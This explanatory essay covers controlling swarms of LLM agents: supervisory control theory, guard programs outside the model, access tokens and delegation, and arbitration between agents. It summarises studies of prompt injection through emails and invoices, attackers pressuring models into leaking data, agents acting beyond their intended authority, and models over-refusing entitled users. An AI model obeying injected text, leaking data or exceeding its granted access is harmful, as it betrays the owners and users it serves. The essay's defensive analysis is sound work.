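Supervisory control theory deals with systems in which some events cannot be prevented. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes a system as a sequence of events. A supervisor, usually a program, watches what has happened so far and decides which events to forbid next. It can forbid controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. In the basic theory, the supervisor cannot make anything happen. Later work, including *Supervisory Control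 with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026), also considers supervisors that can force events.

The theory gives an exact test of whether a supervisor can guarantee a limit. Let L be the set of all histories that could happen, and K the set of histories that the limit permits. (If K contains a history, it also contains every earlier stage of that history.) Let U be the set of uncontrollable events, and let KU stand for every permitted history with one uncontrollable event added at the end. The limit is controllable if:

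KU ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted history, the resulting history must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly the permitted histories if and only if this condition is met.

Suppose the shop's owner sets the limit "no late deliveries from suppliers". An agent can place an order, which is controllable, and the supplier can then deliver late, which is not. Three histories are possible:

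- L = {nothing, order, order then late}
- K = {nothing, order}

"Order" is a permitted history, but the uncontrollable event "late" can follow it, and "order then late" is not in K. The condition fails, so no supervisor can guarantee the limit. The theory also gives the least restrictive limit that would rule out late deliveries. Here that limit permits only "nothing", which means the owner can never order.

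A better limit would apply to something the shop controls. A supervisor can guarantee the limit "Promise customers a delivery date only after the stock has arrived" because it can block the promise. This limit also prevents most of the harm the owner was worried about.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to LLM agents. They treat an agent's own tool calls and messages as controllable, and tool results, incidents and human decisions as uncontrollable. In their main example, an agent starts to release new software, and then an incident leads to a freeze on all releases. If the release finishes by itself once it has started, the supervisor cannot stop it from going live during the freeze. Gu and Zhu found that safe deployment requires a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the release has begun, so they split the release into two phases.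 People can sometimes change a process in this way to guarantee a limit that they could not guarantee before.

A moving drone poses a similar problem because it cannot stop at once. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle with numerical limits on distance from obstacles, tilt, battery charge and altitude. A drone flying at 5 metres a second took about 4 metres to stop after its safety system intervened, so a limit of 1.5 metres would have been too short. They set the drones' limit at 10 metres and let a drone resume only when it was more than 12 metres from the obstacle. A spending limit needs a similar margin. If the shop still expects invoices for £15,000, it has to stop ordering before its balance falls to £15,000.

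The supervisor must also distinguish the cases it treats differently. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives the formal condition, called observability. If the supervisor must forbid an event after one history, it cannot permit that event after another history that looks the same to it. For example, a payment program that has data on amounts but not recipients cannot block a £500 payment to a stranger while allowing £500 to a known supplier.

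Limits can also depend on what has already happened. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. A supervisor can shut all but one of the doors. The two animals must never meet, and they must always be able to get back to where they started. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first. Once the cat has left, the supervisor shuts the mouse in, and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat in, and the mouse may visit only rooms from which it can return. The shop could use the same method for two agents that both want to edit the checkout code.

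The computation is manageable for a maze but not for a whole swarm. If each of the shop's 300 agents can be idle, working or waiting, the group has 3³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁴³. People therefore write separate limits for separate purposes, but limits that are sound individually can conflict. Suppose one limit forbids a refund until the warehouse has logged the returned parcel, and another forbids logging the parcel until the refund has a payment number. Agents could work under either limit, but under both, no customer would get a refund. Ramadge and Wonham show that people need to check limits for such conflicts before combining them.

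### How a limit reaches an LLM agent

The owner can give an LLM agent the limit on price changes in three forms. The simplest is a sentence in its instructions, such as "Never change a price by more than 10 per cent in a day." The second is a read-only record with fields for the type of limit, the products it covers and its expiry date. The third is a program outside the model that compares each proposed price with yesterday's and refuses the change if the difference exceeds the limit.

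Gu and Zhu regard a rule in the model's instructions as only a request. The model receives the rule in the same stream of text as everything else, so an instruction that an attacker hides in a customer's email can compete with the owner's rule. The wording of a request can't sway a program outside the model, because that program checks only the action.

Such a program can also keep count of approvals. In Gu and Zhu's design, each action uses up one approval, so if the owner has approved three releases, the program blocks the fourth. A database record marked "approved" doesn't enforce this limit, because an agent can reuse it repeatedly. Budgets work the same way as counted approvals, with each tool call using up one unit.

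The program controls which actions happen, in what order and how often, but it does not judge their content. An agent with a valid approval could still release software with a flaw that both the tests and the approver had missed. The method also depends on people drawing up a complete list of forbidden situations.

Refusals can also add calls to the model, because it receives a refusal as an error and may try again. Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor which refuses as little as possible at each step can cause far more retries than a stricter one that is equally safe. In their example, an agent must run tests and a security scan before a release, in either order, but after the tests it tends to request the release without waiting for the scan. Requiring the scan first prevents this. With the costs they assume, the stricter rule is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise ask too early more than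 about 72 per cent of the time.

The program must also be separate from whatever it restrains. Borghoff and colleagues at first relied on each vehicle's steering software to apply the safety system's veto. When they simulated an attacker taking over that software, it no longer applied the veto, and none of the resulting collisions were prevented. They then put an independent gate between the steering software and the autopilot, and the gate prevented all of them. The simulation had only three vehicles, but the weakness would be the same in a much larger swarm.

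### Structured Authority Injection

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, tested the structured record. They wanted to let a supervisor correct an LLM that assigns jobs to robots, without relying on chat messages that the model might misread or gradually lose track of. The supervisor fills in a form, and a server rejects it if a field is missing or invalid. Software then places every active record at the start of each prompt that the model receives. The model cannot create, change or delete records, which come in three classes:

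- A constraint states a limit that the model could not have known about, such as "Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs." It can be hard or soft, and it lasts until the supervisor lifts it.
- A priority makes a job or a type of job more urgent, for example because a patient has had a cardiac arrest. It expires when the job, or every job of that type, is complete.
- A strategy describes how the robots should work together, such as by staying in separate parts of the map. It expires at the end of the mission or after a set number of planning rounds.

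If records conflict, constraints outrank priorities, and priorities outrank strategies. Only constraints are strictly boundary conditions, because priorities and strategies steer the model towards something.

Automatic expiry means a busy supervisor doesn't have to remember every old instruction, but it can remove a limit too soon. According to the paper's description, a limit stays until someone lifts it, but the published algorithm also deletes it when the job it concerns is complete. A limit set because a robot's battery is flat, for example, could be deleted while the battery is still flat.

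Tran and colleagues tested the method with nine models in eight simulated scenarios, running each model five times with the records and five times without. In one scenario, an urgent job was in a sealed room that no robot could enter. Four of the models had a success rate of zero without a record, but with a constraint that ruled out the job, three of them reached 75 per cent and the fourth reached 50. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, also went from zero to 100 per cent in a scenario where the robots had to spread out across two zones.

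Other results got worse. When an urgent search job appeared partway through a mission, ASI1 fell from 80 per cent to zero with a priority record, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80 to 17. In a scenario with a corridor one robot wide, GPT-4o fell from 100 per cent to 57 and Llama 3.3 from 43 to zero with a strategy record that limited how many robots could work at once. DeepSeek-R1 used up its output allowance in the corridor scenario before it assigned any jobs. Tran and colleagues left that result out, though a supervisor would have called it a failure.

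Across the 72 combinations of nine models and eight scenarios, the success rate rose in 18, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40, with one left out. The average for the other 71 rose from about 81 to 85 per cent, and almost all of that gain came from the sealed room.

Even this modest gain is hard to credit to the records, because the models without them received only the state of the simulated world, while the others also received the fact or rule that the scenario depended on. Tran and colleagues attribute the differences to the override mechanism, but a model given the information that a room is sealed should do better whatever the format. A fair test would have included a third group that received the same information in an ordinary message. Without one, the experiment cannot show that structured records work better than plain text or that their effect lasts longer.

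The failures are more informative because extra information should not have made the models perform worse. With only five runs each, some of the drops may be due to chance, but those from 80 or 100 per cent to zero suggest that a correct instruction at the top of a prompt can disrupt a model's planning. The models tested were well behind the best current ones, which may perform better. The design does prevent agents from quietly deleting a limit from the record, but it cannot ensure that the model follows that limit.

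### Cases that the limits leave out

All three forms share the weakness that somebody has to think of the limit in advance. *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones* (Cullen, Karafili and colleagues) describes a scenario in which two countries and some aid organisations use a joint swarm to watch for floods. No-fly zones protect clusters of towns, but when an aircraft crashes, the quickest safe route to the surviving crew leads through those zones.

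One of the two countries has written an exception into its drones' rules that lets them cross a no-fly zone in an emergency involving people, while the other requires a senior officer to authorise each crossing. The exception works immediately and without radio contact, but it covers only the situations people foresaw when they wrote it. The officer can consider any circumstances, but the drone must first contact the officer, and communications in this scenario are unreliable.

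Even the written exception has a gap. In the formal version of the rule, the person in danger must belong to the coalition. Taken literally, a drone could cross the zone to look for the aircraft's crew but not for a resident stranded by the flood. The gap is easy to miss because the scenario contains only the first case. (Armed drones raise the further question of whether people who only set limits are in control of them at all.)

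Cullen and colleagues suggest that each drone could adapt a general policy to its own circumstances. This would fill gaps sooner, but the people who wrote the policy would no longer know exactly which limits were in force. It would be more cautious to have agents stop and escalate when no rule clearly fits. However, this depends on the agent recognising that its case is unusual. The drone that leaves a stranded resident behind would not escalate, because a rule covers its case and forbids the flight.

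### Too narrow or too wide

Stricter limits would make gaps of this kind matter less, but they also block useful work. Suppose a typing error puts a £100 coat on sale for £1,000. Under the shop's limit of 10 per cent a day, a pricing agent needs at least 22 days to bring the price back to £100. With a limit of 90 per cent, the agent could correct the error at once, but it could also sell a £100 coat for £10.

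Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, argue for restricting agents no more than necessary. In one of their examples, every robot on a circular track must always move clockwise. This prevents collisions, but a robot that has gone one station too far must travel almost the whole way round, even if the track is empty. They call a useful law minimal if no other useful law imposes only some of its restrictions. Agents under a minimal law have more room to adapt when their goals or surroundings change. Finding a useful law is computationally hard in general, and so is relaxing one.

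But a law is minimal only relative to the harms its designer has listed. Removing every restriction the list does not require may also remove one that happened to prevent an unforeseen harm. The clockwise rule, for instance, might also have kept robots from reversing into a person walking behind them. Minimal laws therefore suit a closed track better than a shop with customers in it.

Narrow limits can halt correct work as well as errors. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a program that checks the data each LLM agent passes to the next against a fixed contract. Elina tested it in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with errors planted in the data. The program caught an insurance payout of €1,310 that should have been €810, but 35 of its 94 halts were false alarms. Most of these came from a fault that carried settings over from earlier trials. Another 12 involved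 cases the rules had not allowed for. For example, the program treated "no known allergies" as missing information, and it halted correct refusals of insurance claims because it expected a payout.

The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows because the scoring in several counted false alarms as successes. Elina later corrected this. If halts that could not be traced to a real error count as failed work, the agents did worse with the program than without it in four of the six workflows. That scoring is harsh, since a person could release a wrongly halted case within minutes. But every halt needs a person's attention, and a swarm may produce more halts than its supervisors can handle.

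Across all six workflows, the program stopped 58 real errors and raised 35 false alarms, so the false alarms are worth accepting if an error that gets through does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a false alarm (35 ÷ 58). In hospital triage, where the program stopped five real errors and raised 17 false alarms, an error must do at least 3.4 times as much harm. A wrong allergy record easily does, but a misspelt street name may not.

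Wide limits did not prevent every harm either. An agent in the e-commerce workflow repeatedly double-counted revenue. The program detected this, but the rule only triggered a warning, so the work continued. A false statement that broke no rule would not have triggered a warning.

Elina recommends starting each new set of rules in a mode that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. A week of these records would show the shop's owner how often a limit on price changes would block legitimate corrections, but real errors could get through during that week. The records would not reveal harmful actions that no limit covers, so the owner would still have to check what the agents did to find those.

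## Access rules: what each agent can reach

A boundary condition has to describe the actions it forbids, so whoever writes it must foresee them. An access rule needs less foresight. The owner of the imaginary shop only has to decide whether a pricing agent needs customers' card details for its work. If it doesn't, the owner can block access to them without having to imagine everything the agent might do with them.

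### Removing the key

The owner can keep an agent away from the payroll file by writing "Do not open the payroll file" in its instructions, or by storing the file where the agent's credentials (passwords or anything else it presents to get access) don't work. The instruction is only a request, which an attacker's hidden text may override (prompt injection), but the access rule holds whatever the agent decides.

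Muruaga (2026) bases the whole design in *Bounded Agents* on this difference. An attacker can induce an agent with an external messaging tool to send documents to strangers, but an agent without such a tool cannot send them, whatever text it reads. Muruaga therefore assumes that some attacks on the model will succeed and asks what the agent has the authority to do afterwards.

Access rules can't prevent every misuse, because agents need some access to be useful. An agent that pays refunds must be able to move money, and its credential works equally well for deserved and undeserved refunds. Muruaga's design explicitly leaves the choice between them to the agent.

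### Identity, least privilege and expiry

To apply different rules to different agents, the shop's systems must be able to tell them apart. People often skip this step and share their own passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency. If all 300 agents log in as the owner, the log shows the owner's name beside every price change, and the owner can't shut out one agent without changing the password for all of them. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it.

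The owner then decides what each identity may reach. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A pricing agent, for example, needs costs and competitors' prices but not customers' addresses. This principle is hard to apply to LLM agents. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's necessary actions aren't fully predictable. If a pricing agent tries to get data on delivery costs, it may have found a better way to set prices or strayed from its task. The owner can make it request a new grant, but every request takes some of the owner's attention.

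An owner can grant access through a role or through individual capabilities. With a role, the owner defines "refund agent" once and assigns it to 20 agents, each of which can then refund any order. With a capability, an agent receives an access token, a small signed file that lets it refund up to £40 on order 5,831 and do nothing else. Roles are easier to manage, but they give each agent all the access that any agent in that role might need.

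*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes access tokens whose holder can make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. An agent that wants help with part of a job can give the helper such a copy. However, many tokens work for anyone who presents them, including a thief. NIST recommends protocols that make an agent prove it also holds a secret cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

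Credentials should also expire when the work ends. NIST observes that people often run short-lived agents without giving them short-lived credentials. If a helper works for five minutes with a key that is valid for a year, anyone who finds the key in a log file can use it until it expires. A short expiry time limits this risk automatically, and the owner can also revoke a credential early.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

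Carefully chosen grants achieve little if agents can reach things without them. Ambient authority is access that an agent has only because the environment it runs in has it. If the owner runs every agent on a computer that is logged in as the administrator, all 300 can read the payment files, although nobody decided that they should. NHIMG, a group that specialises in identities for software, warned in February 2026 that swarms with such access become hard to audit, because nobody can tell which agent did what. Each agent needs its own isolated workspace as well as its own name, since agents with different names may still share one set of files.

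Coding agents often have ambient authority, because a developer who starts one on a laptop under their own account usually gives it access to everything that account can open, including private files and stored passwords for other systems. NIST recommends running such agents in a sandbox. A sandbox that can connect to outside systems also needs access rules. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a security test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox, because their access was broader than their intended authority.

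An agent with properly granted access can still become a confused deputy, which means that someone without access gets the agent to use its access for them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's customer-service agent where a neighbour's parcel is going, claiming to have offered to collect it. The customer can't open the order database, but the agent can, and it gives out the address. The database checked that the agent was allowed to see the address, but nothing checked whether the customer was.

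Making the agent's access depend on whom it is serving is better than taking the database away, which would prevent this but leave the agent unable to help anyone. While the agent answers Ms Lee, its token gives access only to her orders, and it gets a different token for the next customer. This works less well when the agent acts for the owner, whose rights cover everything. If the agent reads a supplier's invoice containing a hidden instruction while working for the owner, it may carry out that instruction with the owner's rights.

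### Delegating a refund

Agents also give access to one another. Suppose the owner authorises a refund agent to deal with complaints about November's orders, and the refund agent passes the complaints about kettles to a helper:

| | Owner's grant to the refund agent | Refund agent's grant to the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | All orders from November | Kettles ordered in November |
| Actions | Read orders, pay refunds, email customers | Read orders, pay refunds |
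| Total refunds | £500 | £100 |
| Forbidden combination | Changing a customer's bank details and paying that customer | The same |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | Noon |
| Further delegation | One step | None |

Every right in the second column is equal to or narrower than the corresponding right in the first. Muruaga gives an exact rule for this. A scope S has four parts: the resources R that an agent may touch, the types of action A that it may take, the classes of data D that it may see, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform. The helper's scope combines the refund agent's scope, S₁, with the scope that the helper's role normally allows, S₂:

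S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper keeps a permission only if it appears in both its own scope and the refund agent's (∩), but it is bound by a prohibition in either (∪). For example, the helper's role may normally let it read orders, pay refunds and change addresses, but it can't change addresses here because the refund agent doesn't have that right. A program outside the model calculates the resulting scope. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another design for delegation between agents, treats a request for wider rights than the delegator has as malformed, so no one is asked to approve it.

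Like the stock agents' daily spending, the helpers' spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each helper, because ten helpers with £100 each could pay out £1,000. The payment program therefore has to keep one running total of what they spend from the original £500. Muruaga proves that an agent can never affect more than its delegator could, but the proof relies on counting what the chain has already used. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar theorem and adds that the program must reserve money in one indivisible step, because otherwise two helpers could both see that £50 is left and both spend it.

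The records must let someone trace any refund back to a person. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each delegation record contains:

- the giver and the receiver, where the first giver must be a human
- the permitted actions and the policies that apply
- the purpose, in ordinary language and in a numerical form
- the expiry time
- a code calculated from the previous grant, which no longer matches if anyone alters that grant
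- a digital signature

For each refund, the shop's log should record the order, the amount, the time, the agent that paid, the grant it used and the purpose of the payment. The purpose is easy to leave out, but without it the owner could confirm that the helper was entitled to pay £40 and still not know which complaint the money was meant to settle. Muruaga's design blocks any action that it cannot record.

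These designs have much in common, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the agreement comes from a few early sources and is not a settled consensus. It adds that none of the designs has solved the problem of describing a task precisely enough for a machine in terms that people still understand. "Refund the broken kettles" is clear to the owner, but the payment program needs a list of order numbers, and whoever compiles that list decides much of what the owner has authorised.

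Some grants should need approval from more than one person. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegations that are valid only if a set number of a group's members approve, so the shop could require two of its three managers to authorise any refund budget above £1,000.

### Cancelling a grant

Suppose the owner discovers at 11 a.m. that the refund agent has been refunding kettles that arrived intact, and revokes its grant. The helper's grant still has an hour and £60 left. If the payment program checks only that grant, the refunds will continue.

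AGENTCAP avoids this by checking the whole chain each time. The program starts with the helper's token and works back to the owner's grant. At every step, it checks the signature, whether the rights became narrower, and whether anyone has revoked the grant. A single failure invalidates the chain, even if it passed an earlier check. The owner can therefore cancel all the grants below the first one without knowing how many helpers exist. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report that measured about 0.22 milliseconds for each step, so checking a chain of ten steps would take about 2 milliseconds.

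The revocation still has to reach the program. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a central service makes revocation simpler but adds a delay to each request, while revoking tokens that systems check offline remains an open problem. If the payment program loses its connection at 11, the helper can keep using its token until it expires at noon. Ten-minute tokens would shorten that period, but the shop would have to issue 1,800 an hour if all 300 agents used them.

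Revoking access is more complicated when several agents share a helper. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared helper keeps its access after one grant is revoked if another independent chain still authorises it. This is appropriate if the refund agent was at fault, since another agent may still need the helper. But if an attacker has taken over the helper itself, it should not keep that access, and its owner must be able to suspend it regardless of the grants it holds.

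Revocation is also a drastic response to a suspicion. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. As soon as the refund agent behaves oddly, the shop could stop the helper from making payments but let it keep reading orders, then restore its full rights if the alarm proves false. Neither suspension nor revocation recovers money the helper has already paid out.

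### Language models as gatekeepers

All of these designs put the checks in a program outside the language model. In many assistants, the model itself receives the confidential data and decides what to tell each user instead.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models handle several users at once. In the first of three tests, people of different rank sent a model conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive ordered a halt to a project while an engineer asked to continue it. The model had to decide which instructions to follow, giving priority to the higher-ranked person in a conflict, and then carry them out. The instructions included conditions that a program could check, such as a word limit.

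In the second test, the model guarded information such as a salary database and had a list of the people allowed to see it. Another model played users who asked for the information over up to ten rounds. Some unauthorised users falsely claimed permission, pressured the model or invented a role for themselves. The privacy score measured whether the model kept the information from unauthorised users, and the utility score measured whether it still helped authorised ones. In the third test, the model had to arrange a meeting among people who were free at different times.

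The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
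| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average (90.5), ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (87.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (85.6). Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the 26 models at both choosing and carrying out instructions. Nearly every model got worse at carrying out instructions when the users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 per cent to 62, although GLM-5.3 fell only from about 94 to 91.

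Most models sacrificed either privacy or helpfulness. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but often refused people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped nearly all of those people, but a closer analysis found that it disclosed something to an unauthorised user in 36 per cent of conversations. Attackers also had more success when they persisted. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a single-question test would have missed most of the problem.

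The models' behaviour also depended on who else was in the conversation. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when other users were present, but it leaked in 32 per cent of conversations when Yang and colleagues left it alone with an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78 to 90 after the same change. Testing either model in only one setting would therefore have given a wrong picture of how it behaved in the other.

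The users and companies were invented, and the chat interfaces merged all the users' messages into one labelled stream, which probably made it harder to keep them separate. Newer models may also do better. Even so, Yang and colleagues favour authorisation checks outside the model, and their test supports this approach because it supplied a list of who could see what. An ordinary program that knows who is asking can apply such a list without being swayed by pressure or false claims. The model can still interpret the question and write the answer, provided it receives only the data the person asking may see.

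Muruaga tested outside checks against the worst case, in which the model has already given in to an attack. The test inserted the attacker's action straight after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and online tasks, the checks cut the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. A declaration of what the task should involve, fixed before the agent started, cut destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulative ones from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

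The checks took a fraction of a millisecond, but they blocked some useful work. The agents' success rate at their real tasks was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another. Some attacks still got through. Access rules can't stop every attack, because an attacker can sometimes do harm with actions that the task requires.

### The combination problem

A list of who may see what also fails when someone can work out a secret by combining information they are allowed to see. For example, someone allowed to see the average salary in each department can learn an individual's salary if that person is the only member of their department. Such cases become more common when there are many agents.

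*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents with separate tables. One table matches customer numbers to names, another lists what each customer number bought, and the third contains insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. Each agent's answer is harmless on its own and uses only data that the agent is allowed to share.

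Tighter limits on each agent can't fully solve this. Suppose a safe's code is the single digit 7. One agent stores a randomly chosen digit, 5. Another adds the code to that digit and stores the last digit of the sum, 2 (7 + 5 = 12). Neither stored digit reveals anything on its own, because each is compatible with every code from 0 to 9. But someone who has both can open the safe, because 7 is the only digit that can be added to 5 to give a number ending in 2. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents work one after another, the system as a whole can reveal much more than any one agent does, even if each agent's output reveals only a bounded amount about its own secret.

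Patil and colleagues measured the problem in 119 scenarios, with harmful questions in some and harmless ones in others. Both kinds required answers from several agents. They gave the attacking model a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. When the defending models merely reasoned step by step before answering, two of the three blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of the harmful questions. Patil and colleagues then tried two remedies:

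- Each agent considers what the questioner might already know and be trying to find out. The agents then blocked 89 to 97 per cent of harmful questions, but success on harmless ones fell to between 53 and 62 per cent, compared with 65 to 76 for simpler methods.
- The agents pool what they have been asked and have answered, then vote, and one vote is enough to refuse. They blocked 86 to 90 per cent of harmful questions and succeeded on 66 to 70 per cent of harmless ones.

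Voting did better overall, but the pooled record combines pieces that the separate tables kept apart, so it needs strict protection of its own. Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions are harmful, and a remedy raises the share it blocks from 31 to 89 per cent but lowers the success rate on the rest by ten percentage points. It would prevent about six leaks and lose 99 useful answers, which may be acceptable for medical records but not for kettle sales. Agents can also leak information without being attacked. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, cites a benchmark in which leading agents leaked much of the private information they needed for a legitimate shared task.

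Muruaga's forbidden combinations offer a more predictable remedy. The owner could let an agent read customer records or send messages outside the shop, but not both in one session, and a program would enforce this by tracking the agent's earlier actions. But somebody has to list the dangerous combinations, and 40 types of action make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Muruaga's guarantee assumes that the list is complete and that an attacker cannot carry anything from one session to the next, so it doesn't cover an agent that saves a customer list on Monday for another to send on Tuesday. The example rule would also stop customer-service agents from looking up an order and emailing the customer about it, so the owner would need to distinguish messages to that customer from messages to anyone else.

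The owner of a swarm can sometimes avoid giving one agent all the data a task requires by dividing the work differently. For example, if a heart monitor turns out to be faulty, warning the buyers requires matching the table of purchases to the table of names. A simple program can take a product number and a warning from the agent, find the buyers and send them the message without showing the agent the list.

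### Standards in late 2026

Booth and colleagues also raise the combination problem, asking how to decide the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether a user may see the result. Their concept paper, published in February 2026, doesn't answer these questions but asks for comments on a planned project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November. The announcement still described the project as planned.

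In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October it followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Most of the components the concept paper lists come from ordinary computing. OAuth is the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, uses it to authorise agents. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM lets an organisation create and remove identities across many systems. These standards cover much of what a single agent needs, but chains of agents are harder. Muruaga notes that an extension of OAuth can record who acted for whom, but does not itself calculate narrower rights at each step. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification meant to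 carry such restrictions along a chain, and *InterSAGE* (2026) lists a draft internet standard for recording which human a delegation came from.

Companies and governments are acting before the standards settle. The Coalition for Secure AI published the first version of its industry guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. Nvidia has released a platform that controls agents' identity and access while they run, with optional monitoring in hardware, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). But in August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government still had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

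Many systems fall back on asking a person whenever an agent needs more access, but NIST warns of confirmation fatigue here too. It mentions that AI companies are developing "flight plans" as an alternative, where a person approves a set of actions in advance. The shop's owner could approve the data and tools for a morning's refunds in one decision, and the agents' tokens could then cover exactly those and expire at noon.

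The NIST project will at first cover only agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which for the shop means the suppliers' agents and any that customers send to buy on their behalf. The owner can decide what those agents may reach in the shop's own systems, but cannot issue their identities or limit what they do elsewhere. If a customer has given an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

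## Arbitration: who decides when agents or instructions conflict

Limits and access rules leave many disputes unresolved. The owner of the imaginary shop can keep a supplier's agent out of the customer records, but the shop and the supplier can still disagree about when a delivery is due. The second premise of the argument for indirect control therefore also requires people to set up procedures for settling disputes, including ones nobody foresaw.

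### Four kinds of conflict

Agents can compete for a resource, disagree about a fact or serve principals with different goals. They can also face two valid limits that no action satisfies. The shop might have one conflict of each kind:

- Two customer-service agents have each promised the last blue kettle to a different customer.
- A stock agent expects a delivery of coats on Tuesday, the date in the supplier's email. A pricing agent expects it on Friday, the date on the courier's website.
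- The shop's stock agent wants 50 kettles a week, but the supplier's agent wants to deliver 600 at once.
- One limit forbids selling a kettle for less than the shop paid, and another forbids charging more than the cheapest competitor. The shop paid £18 and a competitor charges £15, so every price breaks a limit.

The owner can settle the dispute over the last kettle by picking a customer. A ruling on the delivery date is less useful, because it only settles which date the agents act on, and a call to the courier might reveal the right one. The owner has no authority over the supplier's agent, so both businesses must consent to an arbiter for that dispute. When two limits clash, the agents have done nothing wrong, and the owner should change one of the limits. Otherwise the conflict will return whenever a competitor sells at a loss.

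An arbiter chooses between competing claims, while an approver accepts or refuses a single action. If an approver refuses a payment, the money stays where it is. But if two customers expect the same kettle and the arbiter refuses to choose between them, the conflict remains. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests, but an arbiter cannot grant every conflicting claim. Having to choose may make arbiters read more carefully, although they could still get into the habit of siding with whichever claim appears first on the screen.

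### Four ways to decide

| Method | What it needs | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of precedence | A ranking, and proof of where each claim ranks | Milliseconds if a program applies it | Equal ranks, or a ranking that gives a bad result in an unusual case |
| Negotiation among agents | Something that each side can give up | Seconds to days, depending on the number of rounds | Deadlock, or a deal at the expense of someone absent |
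| Ruling by another agent | The evidence, and power over the outcome | Seconds to minutes | The arbiter makes the same mistake as the agents, or one side manipulates it |
| Escalation to a person | Someone who is available and understands the case | Minutes to hours | A queue, a hasty ruling or no answer |

A fixed order can rank people, as when an owner outranks a manager, or types of instruction, as when constraints outrank priorities in Structured Authority Injection. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an exact definition of what an agent should then do. Let I be the set of instructions it has received. The active instructions, which it should follow, are:

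A = I − {i : some j in I outranks i and conflicts with i}

Two instructions conflict if following one would violate the other. An instruction also conflicts with one from a higher-ranked principal if it requires action outside the scope that principal authorised.

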